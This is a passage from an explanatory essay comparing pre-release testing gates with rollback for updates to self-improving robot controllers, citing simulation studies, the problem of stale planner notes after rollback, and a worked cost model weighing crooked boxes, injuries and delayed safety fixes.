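None of these gates checks for harm, but Yang and Xu tested one that does (*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, 2026). A language model controls their simulated arm by following written instructions, and each candidate update revises those instructions instead of retraining the controller. To pass, a candidate must succeed in at least three more of 72 episodes than the current instructions, and it may not touch the table in more episodes than they do. A candidate with no real effect meets the three-episode margin about 28% of the time.

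In later tests on unfamiliar tasks, the arm touched the table in seven episodes, six of them with instructions the gate had accepted. One accepted version did so in 2 of 198 episodes. At that rate, it had about a 48% chance of completing 72 episodes without a contact, so the gate could easily miss the problem. In other runs, the gate rejected candidates over one or two contacts, too few to show that they were more dangerous. The original instructions never led to a contact in these tests, but the arm used up its allowance of model requests more often with them and so did less grasping.

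### What rollback can restore

A compromise between the two methods is to try the candidate in service while keeping the old version available. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* describes a system in which the robot tries the candidate on the skills it was trained to improve and falls back on the old version, or on a scripted movement, if the candidate fails. The system can drop a bad candidate early but adopts a good one only at the end of the trial period. In simulation, it reached 73.8% success on new starting positions, compared with 65.8% for a version that retrained on a fixed schedule and released every update unchecked. Some of that gain may come from retraining at better times. On three real tasks, the system reached 50.0% success, compared with 38.3% for a robot whose controller never changed.

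This system also shows why restoring the old controller may not restore the robot's old behaviour. During the trial, the robot's planning software saves notes for later use, such as advice to stop using the learned controller for a certain grasp. If the new controller caused the failures behind that advice, the advice is wrong for the old one, but it stays in memory after the rollback. The researchers therefore mark such notes as unverified whenever a trial ends in adoption or rollback. The peg experiment had a related flaw, because its rollback restored the controller's parameters but not the learner's record of past scores. Later rounds could therefore compare new versions with the score of a version that had been rolled back.

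For this reason, Luo and colleagues recommend restoring a whole set of compatible software. Because rollback can't repair physical damage, they also want to set limits on what a candidate may do before running its first trial.

### Comparing the costs

A maker can compare the two approaches by estimating what each costs per candidate, on average:

rollback alone = q × L

gate, then rollback = q × m × L + (1 − q) × f × D + T

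where

- q is the chance that a candidate is a regression
- L is the loss a regression causes before the maker reverses it
- m is the chance that the gate misses a regression
- f is the chance that the gate refuses a good candidate
- D is the loss from delaying a good candidate
- T is the cost of running the gate's tests

Suppose one candidate in ten for the warehouse robot is a regression. The gate misses 10% of regressions and blocks 20% of good candidates, and its tests cost $600. A good update saves $2,000 a day, and blocking it delays it by 15 days, so D is $30,000. The gate then costs an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × $30,000 + $600, or $6,000, per candidate, not counting the cost of the regressions it misses.

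If a regression makes the robots set down an extra 10% of boxes crooked, the fleet of 500 produces 10,000 more crooked boxes a day. Straightening them at $2 each costs $20,000 a day. The table compares three cases. In the last one, a regression causes one extra injury a day for a week, the maker counts each injury as $500,000, and the gate misses half of such regressions because they are hard to detect.

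| Regression | L | Rollback alone | Gate, then rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crooked boxes, always reversed after a day | $20,000 | $2,000 | $6,200 |
| Crooked boxes, but a quarter of regressions go unnoticed for two weeks | $85,000 | $8,500 | $6,850 |
| Injuries | $3,500,000 | $350,000 | $181,000 |

Rollback alone is cheaper for crooked boxes if it works quickly every time, but not if the detector misses a quarter of regressions, as it did in the peg experiment. With these figures, a gate that misses 10% of regressions saves money whenever a regression would cost more than about $67,000 before it is reversed. The gate would also save money if half of all candidates were regressions, even with quick reversal, because rollback alone would then cost $10,000 per candidate and the gate $4,600.

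When a regression could injure someone, even a pre-release test that misses half of all regressions is far better than none. Many people would object to putting a price on an injury at all, and a total cost doesn't show that the maker saves money by releasing sooner while the workers beside the robot take the risk. A maker can avoid this problem by first ruling out any release policy that adds to the risk of injury, then comparing the costs of the rest.

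Staged release changes the calculation much more for crooked boxes than for injuries. If only five robots run the candidate, the extra crooked boxes cost $200 a day, and the maker would notice them quickly. Those five robots would cause an extra injury only about once in 100 days, so the candidate would almost certainly reach the whole fleet before anyone noticed the increase in injuries.

The maker can therefore keep its strict rules about collisions with people and distance from them, and accept that these will delay some good updates. For crooked boxes, it can set a looser limit and rely on staged release and rollback to deal with problems that the tests miss.

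### When the blocked update is a safety fix

Blocking an update can also hurt people, because the old version keeps causing injuries that the update would have prevented. Suppose the current controller backs into somebody once in 100,000 episodes, which is about once a day across the fleet, and an update would halve that rate. If the gate wrongly blocks the update for 15 days, seven or eight more people get hit. With a 20% chance of a wrong block, the gate leads to an average of 1.5 extra injuries for each fix of this kind.

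The maker can reduce the risk of delaying a fix by making the robots slow down near people, or keeping them out of shared aisles, until the fix passes, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving before its new software was ready. It can also approve a safety fix that leaves a few more boxes crooked than the gate would normally allow. People in a hurry will be tempted to call every update a safety fix, so this exemption should apply only if the candidate does better in scenarios that reproduce the original fault. The exemption shouldn't cover tests that involve people, because a rushed fix for reversing could make the robot worse at stopping for somebody in front of it. A simulator can check for that overnight.
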